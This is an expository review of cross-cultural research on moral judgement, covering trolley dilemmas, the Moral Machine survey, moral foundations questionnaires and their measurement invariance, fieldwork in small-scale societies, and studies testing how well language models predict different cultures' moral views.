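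Personal force made the killing less acceptable in all three groups of countries. In the trolley version, it lowered the average acceptability rating by 0.85 points in the Eastern group, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. The evidence that force matters more when the death is a means of saving others was strong in the Western group but inconclusive in the other two.

An inconclusive result does not mean that there is no effect. The researchers planned for 1,800 participants in each group, but after exclusions this experiment had only 323 in the Eastern group and 690 in the Southern. They excluded 81% of the whole sample, mostly people who already knew such dilemmas, but also people who failed attention checks or found the questions confusing. When they included everyone, the evidence for an effect in the trolley version became strong in the Eastern group too, but the evidence from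 a second version, set on a speedboat, remained inconclusive there.

Some apparent cultural differences may also come from confusion, since people who misunderstand who will die in a dilemma can't reveal much about how they weigh deaths. About 19% of Eastern participants found the material confusing, compared with 9% of Western ones, and the speedboat dilemmas were originally written for Americans.

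Bago and colleagues expected the combination of force and intention to matter more in collectivistic cultures. They found no strong evidence for this using either country-level collectivism scores or participants' answers about themselves. So a label like "collectivist", applied to a person or a country, is not yet a reliable guide to how someone will respond to these cases.

### Consequences, norms and inaction in the United States and Japan

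Someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge to save five people may care little about saving the five, may take the norm against killing very seriously, or may generally prefer to do nothing. The CNI model separates these possibilities by giving each person three numbers between 0 and 1: C for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to moral norms, and I for a general preference for inaction. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews 67 studies that used the model.

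Each dilemma comes in four versions. In one dilemma, the respondent is a hospital director, and a student has caught a contagious virus. In some versions, a drug would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student, who would otherwise survive. In others, the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. Depending on the version, the virus either is deadly to children and the elderly or causes only stomach cramps.

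The model works as if a person follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise, they follow the norm with probability N. If they follow neither, they do nothing with probability I. In the version where the drug kills the student but stops a deadly virus, this gives:

P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose one respondent has C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.6, and another has C = 0.2, N = 0 and I = 0.72. The second respondent ignores the norm but is more reluctant to act.

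| Proposed act | The virus | First respondent acts | Second respondent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug, which kills the student | Deadly | 42% | 42% |
| Give the drug, which kills the student | Causes cramps | 22% | 22% |
| Send the student home, which saves her | Causes cramps | 66% | 42% |
| Send the student home, which saves her | Deadly | 46% | 22% |

The usual trolley problems resemble the top row, where these two people look identical. Only versions in which the norm requires action distinguish them. Gawronski and Ng stress that the three numbers describe patterns in people's answers and don't identify the thinking behind them.

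A study by Speckmann and colleagues compared 392 online workers in the United States and Japan. The Japanese participants had a stronger preference for inaction and were less sensitive to consequences, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in their sensitivity to norms. The researchers had expected the Japanese participants to score higher on all three measures because they would see themselves as more closely bound to others. Instead, the Americans saw themselves as more closely bound to others, and this was unrelated to any of the three measures.

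*Exploring cultural and gender differences in moral judgment* (Qian, Takimoto and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese students and Japanese online workers with existing data from American online workers. The Japanese again had the strongest preference for inaction, while the Chinese and the Americans didn't differ in this preference. This time the Americans were the most sensitive to norms, and the groups didn't differ reliably in sensitivity to consequences. The stronger Japanese preference for inaction is the only one of these differences that both studies found.

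The preference for inaction (I) is the hardest of the three to measure in an individual. When American online workers took the test twice, a month apart, the correlations between their scores were 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I. Two countries can still differ reliably in their average preference for inaction, even when a single person's score is too unstable to be much use.

### Different weights or a different readiness to act

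Cultural differences could appear in a preference model as different weights on the same considerations, or as differences in how readily people act on weights they share.

Fear of making a mistake could cause the second kind of difference. If wrongly acting is three times as bad as wrongly doing nothing, a person should act only when at least 75% sure that acting is right. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 50% is enough. A modeller can represent this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score for acting.

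This example uses invented numbers and the Bradley–Terry rule. People in country A score saving five people 1 point higher than saving one, and subtract nothing for acting. People in country B use the same scores but subtract 1 point for acting. People in country C also subtract nothing for acting, but they score the two outcomes equally.

| Country | Save the five if this takes an act | Save the five if this takes doing nothing |
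|---|---|---|
| A: difference of 1, no penalty | 73% | 73% |
| B: difference of 1, penalty of 1 | 50% | 88% |
| C: no difference, no penalty | 50% | 50% |

Respondents in countries B and C give the same answers to an ordinary trolley problem. Researchers can distinguish the two countries only if they include cases in which doing nothing saves the larger group.

*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* argues that culture mainly changes how ready people are to act. American students had assigned values to 23 kinds of people, from terrorists to nuns, by comparing each with a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. The researchers used these values to predict whom students in Britain and China would save and how long they would take to decide.

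In their model, evidence builds up in small, noisy steps until it reaches one of two boundaries, "do something" or "do nothing". A person who starts nearer to "do nothing" needs more evidence to act. For British students choosing between individuals, the best-fitting starting point was 10% of the way from the middle to that boundary. When the choice was between groups, British students' data needed no shift from the middle, but the best-fitting shift for Chinese students was 57%. Including this shift increased the variation the model explained in the Chinese data from 32% to 93%.

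This is good evidence that readiness to act matters, but weaker evidence that everyone shares the same values. The 93% refers to averages over 39 students, grouped by how similar the Americans had rated the two options. The theory treats differences between individuals' answers as noise, and averaged data can't test that assumption. Students in three countries would also be expected to save a nun over a terrorist, and two nations could agree about that but disagree about age or dependents. The British students took the test in a laboratory and the Chinese students on their own computers, which might account for some of the difference between them.

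Qian and colleagues, however, found no stronger preference for inaction among Chinese participants than among Americans, though they used different dilemmas and a different measure. A bias in readiness to act also can't fully explain the Moral Machine results, although the researchers behind the value-based model suspect that it explains earlier cross-cultural findings as well as their own. The website randomised which group would die if the car stayed on course, so a general reluctance to swerve would weaken all the other preferences. But the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for the young and a weaker preference for humans over pets, so countries apparently also differ in at least some of their weights.

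### What a country's average implies about one person

Suppose the average weight on sparing the young is 0.5 in one country and 0.3 in another, and individual weights in both countries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. If we pick one person at random from each country, the difference between their weights will average 0.2, with a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85. The person from the second country will have the larger weight about 41% of the time.

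A survey that accurately measured the weights of 10,000 people in each country would establish the difference between the averages beyond reasonable doubt. But someone guessing which of the two countries a person came from, knowing only that person's weight, would be right just 57% of the time. Both countries favour the young on average, but 20% of people in the first and 31% in the second have a negative weight, which means they favour the elderly.

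Nationality would be very informative if the gap between the averages were large enough. If the second country's average were −0.7, for example, a random person from there would have the larger weight only 8% of the time.

To tell these situations apart, researchers need the spread of weights within each country. In the invented example, with equal numbers of people from each country, the difference between countries accounts for 2.7% of the variation in weights. In Elbæk and colleagues' survey of self-reported morality, differences between countries accounted for between 4.4% and 12.3% of the variation. For the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues report each country's averages but not the spread between individuals within each country.

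They have published the individual answers, so others could estimate that spread with a hierarchical model.

In the trolley study, about half of participants would push the man in Footbridge, so the variance of their yes-or-no answers is about 0.25. If the countries' percentages had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 0.01, country would account for roughly 4% of the variation in answers. The other 96% would include both lasting disagreements between people in the same country and answers that people might change the next day.

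### Who visits the website

The Moral Machine's visitors were not a random sample. Among those who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. In the 42-country study, Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. They accept that this may be one reason so many participants were willing to push the man in Footbridge.

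The Moral Machine researchers tested whether their unrepresentative sample affected the results for the United States. They gave more weight to visitors from under-represented groups so that the sample matched census data on age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians. Bigman and Gray found the same general pattern when they gave simple forced choices to roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain.

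These checks support the overall pattern in two rich countries. Comparisons between countries remain a problem, because the people who visit such a website may be fairly typical in one country and a small, wealthy minority in another. Some of the difference between those two countries' averages would then come from who took part. Awad and colleagues point out that their clusters resemble established cultural groupings and that economic measures predict the answers, which would be unlikely if the data were just noise. But uneven recruitment could also follow wealth and culture, so these findings don't rule it out.

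### Forced choices and equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave respondents no way to say that the car should ignore age altogether, and better sampling wouldn't fix this. Bigman and Gray therefore asked direct questions about how to program cars and randomly assigned participants to one of two formats. In one, participants had to choose which group the car should save. In the other, they could also choose to treat both groups equally.

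When respondents had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% chose equal treatment on age. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. In a separate study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, sex and status.

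In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording. The first two answers mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had themselves tried a more neutral wording in another study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Most people still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law.

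Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who thought age shouldn't count could have ignored it. Each scenario varied in at least two ways, so these visitors could have based their decision on something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

The average effect of age was 0.49, too large for 80% of visitors to have ignored age. If they had, it couldn't have been more than 0.20, even if everyone else had always spared the young. Either the visitors held different views from Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people who want equal treatment as a policy still favour the young when they have to choose. The second explanation fits the answers about men and women, where both formats drew on the same pool of people.

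After making their 13 decisions, Moral Machine visitors could also set a slider for each feature, moving it towards one group or leaving it in the middle to treat both equally. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was equal treatment for sex, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians versus passengers, but not for species, number of lives, age or obeying the law. Results clearly conflicted only for social status, where visitors favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but set the slider to equality.

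The sliders also had a weakness, because each started at a rough estimate of the user's preference based on the earlier choices. Over 99% of users moved at least one slider, but people often adjust too little from a given starting point. The results consistently show that few people want cars to consider social status, but they don't settle the public's view on age.

A model fitted to forced choices may therefore correctly predict whom a person will spare but misrepresent the policy that person wants. Adding more scenarios of the same kind won't fix this. The simplest remedy is to include an "ignore this feature" answer option, worded as bluntly as the others.

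### The German rule on personal features

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued rules that Awad and colleagues compare with their survey results. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which agrees with the survey. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young. It leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

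The survey doesn't refute the prohibition, because a majority's preference doesn't make something right. Bigman and Gray also question whether such choices show what people want from cars. If the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, they argue, a racial bias in the answers wouldn't mean that people wanted cars that discriminate by race.

Awad and colleagues agree that policymakers needn't follow public opinion. But they argue on practical grounds that a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many people would accept the explanation, at least in the abstract.

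A programmer who follows Rule 9 has to leave age out of the car's decisions, even though a psychologist who left it out of a model would mispredict many people's choices.

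## Questionnaires and fieldwork on what counts as morally relevant in different societies

A preference model can't weigh a feature that nobody included. Researchers wrote the scenarios for the Moral Machine and the trolley surveys beforehand, so the results show how strongly people in many countries respond to features such as age or the number of lives, but not whether those people would have chosen the same features.

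Societies differ in what they consider morally relevant about trophy hunting. In Europe and North America, people mostly argue about whether killing animals for sport is wrong in itself. Ogutu (2026) reports in *Living with danger* that the people Darragh Hare's research team talked to in rural Tanzania and Zimbabwe argued about who benefits, who gets the meat and who decides where hunting takes place. A model whose only feature is "killed for sport" might estimate that the feature has almost no weight for one of these villagers and leave out everything the villager cares about.

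Some societies also treat as moral what others treat as custom. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews comparisons in which people in India and Brazil treated as moral many rules that Americans regarded as conventions or personal choices. Richard Shweder, who studied moral judgements in India and the United States, distinguished three kinds of ethics. Autonomy concerns individuals' rights and welfare, community concerns the group and people's roles in it, and divinity concerns the soul. A model that counts only harms to people cannot represent, for example, the view among Brahmins in India that it is immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death.

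### Six values in one questionnaire

Moral foundations theory extends Shweder's list. Its original questionnaire covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, split fairness into equality and proportionality and wrote a new questionnaire. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

| Value | What it concerns | One of the statements, paraphrased |
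|---|---|---|
| Care | Sparing others physical and emotional harm | We should all care for people in emotional pain. |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | The world would be better if everyone earned the same. |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | People who work harder should end up with more money. |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | Children should learn to be loyal to their country. |
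| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and traditions | Obedience to parents is an important virtue. |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Chastity is an important virtue. |

Each value has six statements. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and their score for a value is the average. The main test covered 3,902 people in 19 countries, just over 200 in each. These are the average scores in five of them:

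| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Kenya | 4.20 | 2.88 | 3.78 | 3.95 | 4.07 | 3.58 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.24 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Egypt had the highest average of all 19 countries on every value except authority, and Japan had the lowest on every value except purity. The Japanese respondents may have cared less about nearly everything, or they may have avoided the top of the scale. One way to correct for differences in scale use is to subtract each country's average over all six values, which is 4.18 for Egypt and 2.73 for Japan. Care is then 0.20 above the country's average in Egypt and 0.30 above it in Japan, so the Japanese seem to give care slightly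 more priority. But this correction would erase a real difference if Egyptians hold all six values more strongly.

The published averages and spreads imply that country accounts for about 14% of the variation in care scores but about 30% in purity scores. Religion accounts for even more of the variation in purity scores, at 46%. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Religion and country overlap heavily in this sample, so these percentages don't separate their effects. Still, a hierarchical model might predict a person's view of chastity better by pooling data from people of the same religion than from people in the same country.

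The correlations between values also vary by country. In most countries, people who score higher on equality score slightly higher on proportionality, but the correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In American data, care and equality form one cluster and the other four values form another. Of the 19 countries, only Ireland and New Zealand had the same two clusters, and in most of the others all six values formed a single cluster. A hierarchical model with a covariance matrix fitted to Americans would predict poorly how much a Kenyan who cares strongly about suffering also cares about loyalty.

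### When equal convictions get different scores

All these comparisons assume that a 4 in Cairo means the same as a 4 in Dublin. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they test it by describing each answer with a simple equation:

answer = intercept + loading × conviction

The loading is how much the answer rises when the person's conviction rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer someone gives at a fixed reference level of conviction. Both should be the same in every country.

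Suppose a translator words one of the four statements on a loyalty scale more strongly, in a way that appeals to readers, and people now answer it 0.8 points higher than equally loyal respondents elsewhere. The country's average rises by 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, although nobody there is more loyal. An error of this size would matter, since the gap between Kenya and Ireland on care is only 0.19.

| Level of invariance | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
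|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong together | Whether both countries have the value at all |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other things, such as voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

The translated scale in the example passes the first two levels but fails the third. A statement about chastity would fail at the metric level if answers to it were closely related to people's concern for purity in one country but barely related to it in another.

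The original questionnaire failed these tests at all three levels in a comparison of Iran and the United States, and the researchers had trouble translating the idea that some acts are wrong because they are "unnatural". A shortened version also failed in 27 countries. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, got a better result from 30 societies. They found the same five values in Western and non-Western samples, but the loadings differed, so the questionnaire passed only the configural level.

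Atari and colleagues found the same six values in all 19 countries with the new questionnaire. To check whether loadings and intercepts also matched across countries, they used a lenient method that allows up to 25% of either to differ for each value.

| Value | Intercepts out of line |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
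| Purity | 39.5% |

Almost all the loadings were similar across countries. Loyalty barely passed the test for equal intercepts and purity failed it, which is a problem because countries seem to differ most on purity. The statement that people should treat the body like a temple did worst on this test. Mistranslation is still unlikely to explain the whole gap of 1.68 points between Egypt and Ireland. If three of the six purity statements each scored 0.8 too high in Egypt, the average would be off by only 0.4. Egypt therefore probably does score higher than Ireland on purity, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

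A questionnaire can also pass every test of invariance and still measure the wrong thing, if it does so equally everywhere. Research on collectivism may have had this problem. According to BlueSky Education's 2026 press release *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, Thomas Talhelm found that older scales mixed duties to family and close friends with general enjoyment of other people's company. He measured only the duties, among 12,247 people in 100 countries. Scores were highest in Africa and South Asia and lowest in North America, Europe and Australia. They predicted real differences better than the older scales did, including whether people expect friends to lie for each other in court.

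This casts doubt on the dilemma studies that found little or no link between collectivism and people's judgements, since their scales may have measured sociability. Those studies would be worth repeating with a measure of duty, which also seems more relevant to a kidney allocation model when one of the patients looks after elderly parents.

Even a better questionnaire can be given to an unrepresentative sample. Atari and colleagues tried to match their samples to each country's mix of ages and genders, but everyone took part online, and PsyPost (2024) quotes their warning that they reached only people with enough education to take part that way. The Swiss and Belgian samples answered in French, and the Kenyan and Nigerian samples in English.

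### Foreigners, political opponents and forests

The Moral Machine has people choose between humans and pets but leaves out forests and coral reefs, which the Moral Expansiveness Scale includes. Respondents to the scale place 30 entities, including people, animals and natural things, in four rings, scored from 3 for a strong personal obligation to 0 for no moral concern. Earlier American research found a regular order, with family and friends at the top, followed by members of one's community, outsiders, nature and, at the bottom, violent criminals.

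In *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern*, Akkuş, Jaeger and colleagues tested this order in 41 cultural groups. The published version covers 6,561 university students surveyed in 2018 and 2019, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* Averaged across the groups, the results matched 11 of the 13 rankings in the American order. The order was most similar to the American one in countries culturally close to the United States.

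Family ranked highest and murderers lowest. Disagreement was greatest over nature. Only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. A separate study in China, *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, also found a ranking that descended from family to wrongdoers, with smaller gaps among people who felt they belonged to humanity as a whole.

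People within a country also disagree about nature. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, combined surveys of students with nationally representative surveys of 640,178 people. Its preprint, *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, reports that at least 25% of respondents valued nature more than humans and about 35% valued humans more. National characteristics, such as a country's level of human development, explained only 5% to 7% of the variation, so a modeller can't determine a person's view from their country alone.

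Placing things in rings is easier than choosing between them, and a student who puts both a refugee and a reef in the second ring might still save the refugee every time. The scale also doesn't measure how much forest would outweigh one life, so it can justify adding nature to a model's features but not giving it a particular weight. Students' views may also be a poor guide to those of people who make a living from the forest. Moral circles seem to vary with circumstances too. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), which analyzed the same data set, found that they were smaller where trust in others was low and people saw more economic inequality.

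### Trolleys and stampedes in Nicaragua and Papua

Fieldwork can reach people whom websites and universities don't. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, tested trolley problems in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua, who live mainly by farming. Trolleys would probably be unfamiliar to most of them, so the researchers added a version with cattle. A stampede is heading for five men, and a bystander can close a gate to divert it towards one man, or push a man off a fence into its path.

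In 2018, 95 villagers said what they would do.

| Danger | Would use the switch or gate | Would push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 93.5% | 78.1% |
| Stampede | 93.9% | 62.1% |

The averages in Awad and colleagues' 42 countries were 81% for the switch and 51% for the push. But each village percentage comes from only about 30 people, so the true figure for pushing a man into the stampede could plausibly lie anywhere between 40% and 80%. Among people who took part in two rounds, mostly with a different scenario each time, the share who refused to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%.

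A second study the next year is more convincing. It included all 120 available adults, who each rated a bystander's decision in four scenarios on a scale from very bad to very good. In every scenario at least 60% called the sacrifice good or very good, and at most 22% called it bad. As evidence that this wasn't just politeness, Winking and Koster point to most participants' unprompted comments. Half of the favourable ratings came with a remark about saving more people, compared with a tenth of the unfavourable ones.

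The villagers also made no distinction between acting and doing nothing. They gave an average rating of 3.58 to a man who calls someone into the path of a truck to save five others, and 3.51 to a man who merely fails to warn someone about to step there. An earlier study of a Maya community in Mexico also found no distinction, though the Maya participants thought both were bad. Winking and Koster mention that people in close-knit communities may imagine the strangers in the story as friends, which could explain the result because Americans also stop making the distinction when they judge friends. The preference for inaction that was so strong in Japan is therefore not a fixed part of moral judgement.

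The villagers' comments are the most useful part for a modeller. One villager said that burying five people is a lot of work for the community. Another said that the Mayangna are few, so five deaths are a great loss, and a third mentioned the children who would be left behind. A standard trolley model includes none of these considerations and counts five deaths as five times one death.

The Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, are also horticulturalists, but they gave the opposite answer. Gawronski and Ng note that the Yali chose to sacrifice one man less often than Canadians in the same study, and less often than any group researchers had tested before. The researchers who tested the Yali think that many feared revenge by the dead man's relatives, which is common there. Their answers may therefore not show that they put little weight on the number of lives or a great deal on the rule against killing.

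Suppose a respondent expects a sacrifice to start a feud that will kill five more people. Then diverting the trolley leads to six deaths and doing nothing leads to five, so someone who cares only about the number of deaths should not pull the switch. A model that counts only the deaths in the story would assign this person a negative weight on saving lives. If the model also had a feature for the feud, it would assign this person the same weight as it assigns a villager in Nicaragua. The revenge explanation is a hypothesis, which a researcher could test by telling participants that nobody will find out who pulled the switch.

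The differences between these two communities are also a reason not to treat "small-scale society" as a moral type. Testing nearly every adult in one village gives a good picture of that village, but testing more of its residents would provide no information about another village.

### Intentions and everyday wrongs

Trolley problems leave out whether the person meant to do it, which matters in most ordinary accusations. In 2016, Clark Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. People in all ten took intentions and excuses into account to some degree, but how much varied widely between societies and between kinds of wrong. Some scholars regard the balance between intentions and outcomes as a major way cultures differ, according to *Morality* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

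A survey that includes only deliberate acts can easily miss differences in how people weigh damage and intention. For example, two people might judge a herder whose cattle ruin a neighbour's crop. One gives the damage a weight of −1 and a bad intention a weight of −2, while the other gives them −2.5 and −0.5. If the herder drove the cattle in on purpose, both judgements total −3. If the cattle got in because a gate broke, only the damage counts, and the totals are −1 and −2.5.

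Iranian and American judgements of everyday situations seem to depend on similar considerations. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) uses 150 short American stories about things like lying, being unfaithful, or lending money to a struggling musician. A panel of four psychiatrists rejected only four as incompatible with Iranian culture, and 25 hospital staff in Tehran rated the rest on scales such as harm to others, illegality and premeditation. The researchers looked for underlying factors that could explain which ratings rise and fall together, and found the same three as in the American data: norm violation, intention and social affect (roughly, how emotional the situation is). One scale, for how social a situation is, fitted the American factors well but not the Iranian ones.

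A sample of 25 university-educated people from one city can't represent Iran. The finding is also narrower than the title suggests. The analysis compares the pattern of ratings, not their level, so two groups can share all three factors even if one judges every lie far more harshly. Still, it is encouraging that concrete stories produced such similar patterns in two countries where the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire had failed every test. People may find it easier to agree on what happens in a story about a lie than on what "unnatural" means.

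*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a much larger study of 90 societies, similarly reports that people in different societies largely agree on whether a particular behaviour is vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless, but disagree about how much that matters. A preference model would represent this as shared features with different weights. More individualistic societies are more tolerant of vulgar behaviour but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

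### Choosing features for an unfamiliar place

That result holds only for the behaviours the researchers thought to include. Fieldwork with small samples is quite good for discovering features they missed, though poor for estimating how much weight people give each one. A percentage estimated from 30 people can be off by 15 points or more, and answers may be hard to interpret when a stranger reads out a story about a runaway trolley through an interpreter. But a large online survey could have repeated the Yali result very precisely without revealing why people refused.

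A model for almost any society can reasonably include harm to others, the number of people harmed, closeness to family and whether someone acted on purpose, although the weight of each feature can vary greatly. There is less reason to expect everyone to distinguish acting from failing to act. Purity and the standing of nature matter greatly to some people and hardly at all to others in the same country, so a model needs both features if the decision involves them, and enough answers from each person to estimate individual weights.

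A general list of morally relevant features won't include burial work, a feud or the right to the meat. It would take little effort to ask people in each new place what ought to count, as Freedman and colleagues did before writing their kidney comparisons. Including an unnecessary feature requires some extra answers, and the feature usually gets a weight near zero, but a model can't learn a weight for a feature the researcher left out, however much data there is.

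## Tests of language models as stand-ins for individuals and cultures

Fitting a preference model requires many answers from each person, and a researcher has to choose the features beforehand. A language model might avoid both problems. The researcher describes a person or a country in a few sentences, asks the moral question in ordinary words, and tells the model to answer as that person or as an average citizen of that country. Nobody has to compare 60 pairs of patients, and the question can include details such as a feud, as well as features such as a patient's age.

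Language models' answers are useful as stand-ins for people's answers only if they match what those people would have said. In this invented example, five people in one country rate how acceptable an act is from 1 to 7, and three language models predict their ratings.

| | Ratings for the five people | Average | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | – |
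| Model with the wrong average | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Model with too little spread | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Model with the wrong individuals | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 2.4 |

The model in the bottom row matches the country's average and range of opinion exactly, but it predicts individuals least accurately. It would pass a test that compares only averages, as most tests so far have done. A test needs the full distribution of answers to detect too little spread, and each person's own answers to detect wrong predictions about individuals.

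### Answering as an average citizen

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to fill in a questionnaire as the average citizen of each of 48 countries. The questionnaire, which Atari and colleagues had tested in 19 countries, covers six values, including care and purity. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), the researchers asked each question ten times and compared the models' answers with those of 90,802 people, after adjusting the human data to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

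The models overestimated how strongly people hold these values in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care in Western countries and underestimate equality and purity in most countries. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

Zewail and colleagues also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries and asked the models the same questions, using local languages for both. The models still underestimated the non-Western answers. The same pattern appeared with a different questionnaire covering 63 countries, so a few badly translated statements are unlikely to explain it.

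Part of the error may come from how people use rating scales. If people in a country tend to choose the top or the middle of the scale, a model that misses this habit will mispredict their answers even if it is right about their moral views. The human sample also came from the internet, so it probably overrepresented educated and globally connected people.

The direction of the errors depends on the model. *AI Psychometrics* reports that earlier models, given the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. Those models weren't answering for a particular country, but their results are a reason not to assume that language models will always score low on purity. The researchers themselves ran their main test in 2024 and write in La Nación that they don't know whether newer models make the same mistakes.

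### Newer models and everyday behaviour

Newer models make related mistakes. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested GPT-5 and then three later models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models predicted how appropriate people in 90 societies would find 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a funeral. More than 25,000 people had rated the same combinations.

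All four models made societies look too similar, with estimates that varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between predicted and actual averages across societies, calculated for each combination and then averaged, was between 0.23 and 0.33. Allowing for random error in the survey and in the models' answers raised it only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

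Ranking societies in the wrong order is a more serious problem than shrinking all the differences between them by the same proportion. If a model halved every difference but ranked the societies correctly, a researcher could correct it by doubling the estimated differences, but doubling them when the order is wrong makes many of the estimates worse.

Other tests give a more favourable impression. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compares 20 models with two international surveys, one covering 19 moral topics in 55 countries, and reports that the best models match the survey answers closely, though less so outside the West. But people almost everywhere agree that certain acts are worse than others, so a model that has learned this general order can match the surveys quite well while capturing little of how countries differ. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, the models were much better at ranking behaviours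 within one society than at ranking societies on one behaviour.

The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. An older result suggests a reason. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) reports that GPT-4's estimates of moral opinion in 63 countries were almost perfectly correlated with its estimates of how liberal or conservative each country was. Real opinion had two dimensions, one for personal and sexual matters and another for violence and dishonesty. If newer models also place countries mainly on a liberal–conservative line, they should do reasonably well on sexual behaviour and badly on matters that have little to do with that line. The results fit this explanation, but nobody has shown that newer models work this way.

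Judging everyday manners is also very different from deciding who should live. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tests whether models can predict which of two countries has the stronger preference in moral trade-offs of the latter kind. Across 864 comparisons between pairs of countries, agreement was 0.086, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Instructing the models to reason step by step sometimes lowered agreement, unless the instructions also included worked examples.

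### Asking in another language

A researcher can ask a model the question in a country's language instead of naming the country. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) introduced MultiTP, a set of Moral Machine dilemmas in 107 languages, and compared 19 models' answers with those of visitors to the Moral Machine website. Most models didn't match human preferences closely. The match was about as good in languages with little text online as in widely used ones, so a shortage of text doesn't seem to be the main problem.

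In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between languages. Their updated study covers 13 openly available models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026. The models judged in six languages whether acts were permissible. In one of the four data sets, speakers of each language had supplied the judgements themselves, so translation could not explain the differences.

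| Language | Match with speakers' majority judgement (weighted F1, where 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Random guessing on a question with two equally common answers would score about 0.5. A score of 0.32 therefore probably reflects trouble with the language or the answer format, as well as any unfamiliarity with the speakers' values. The majority judgement is also harder to predict when speakers disagree more.

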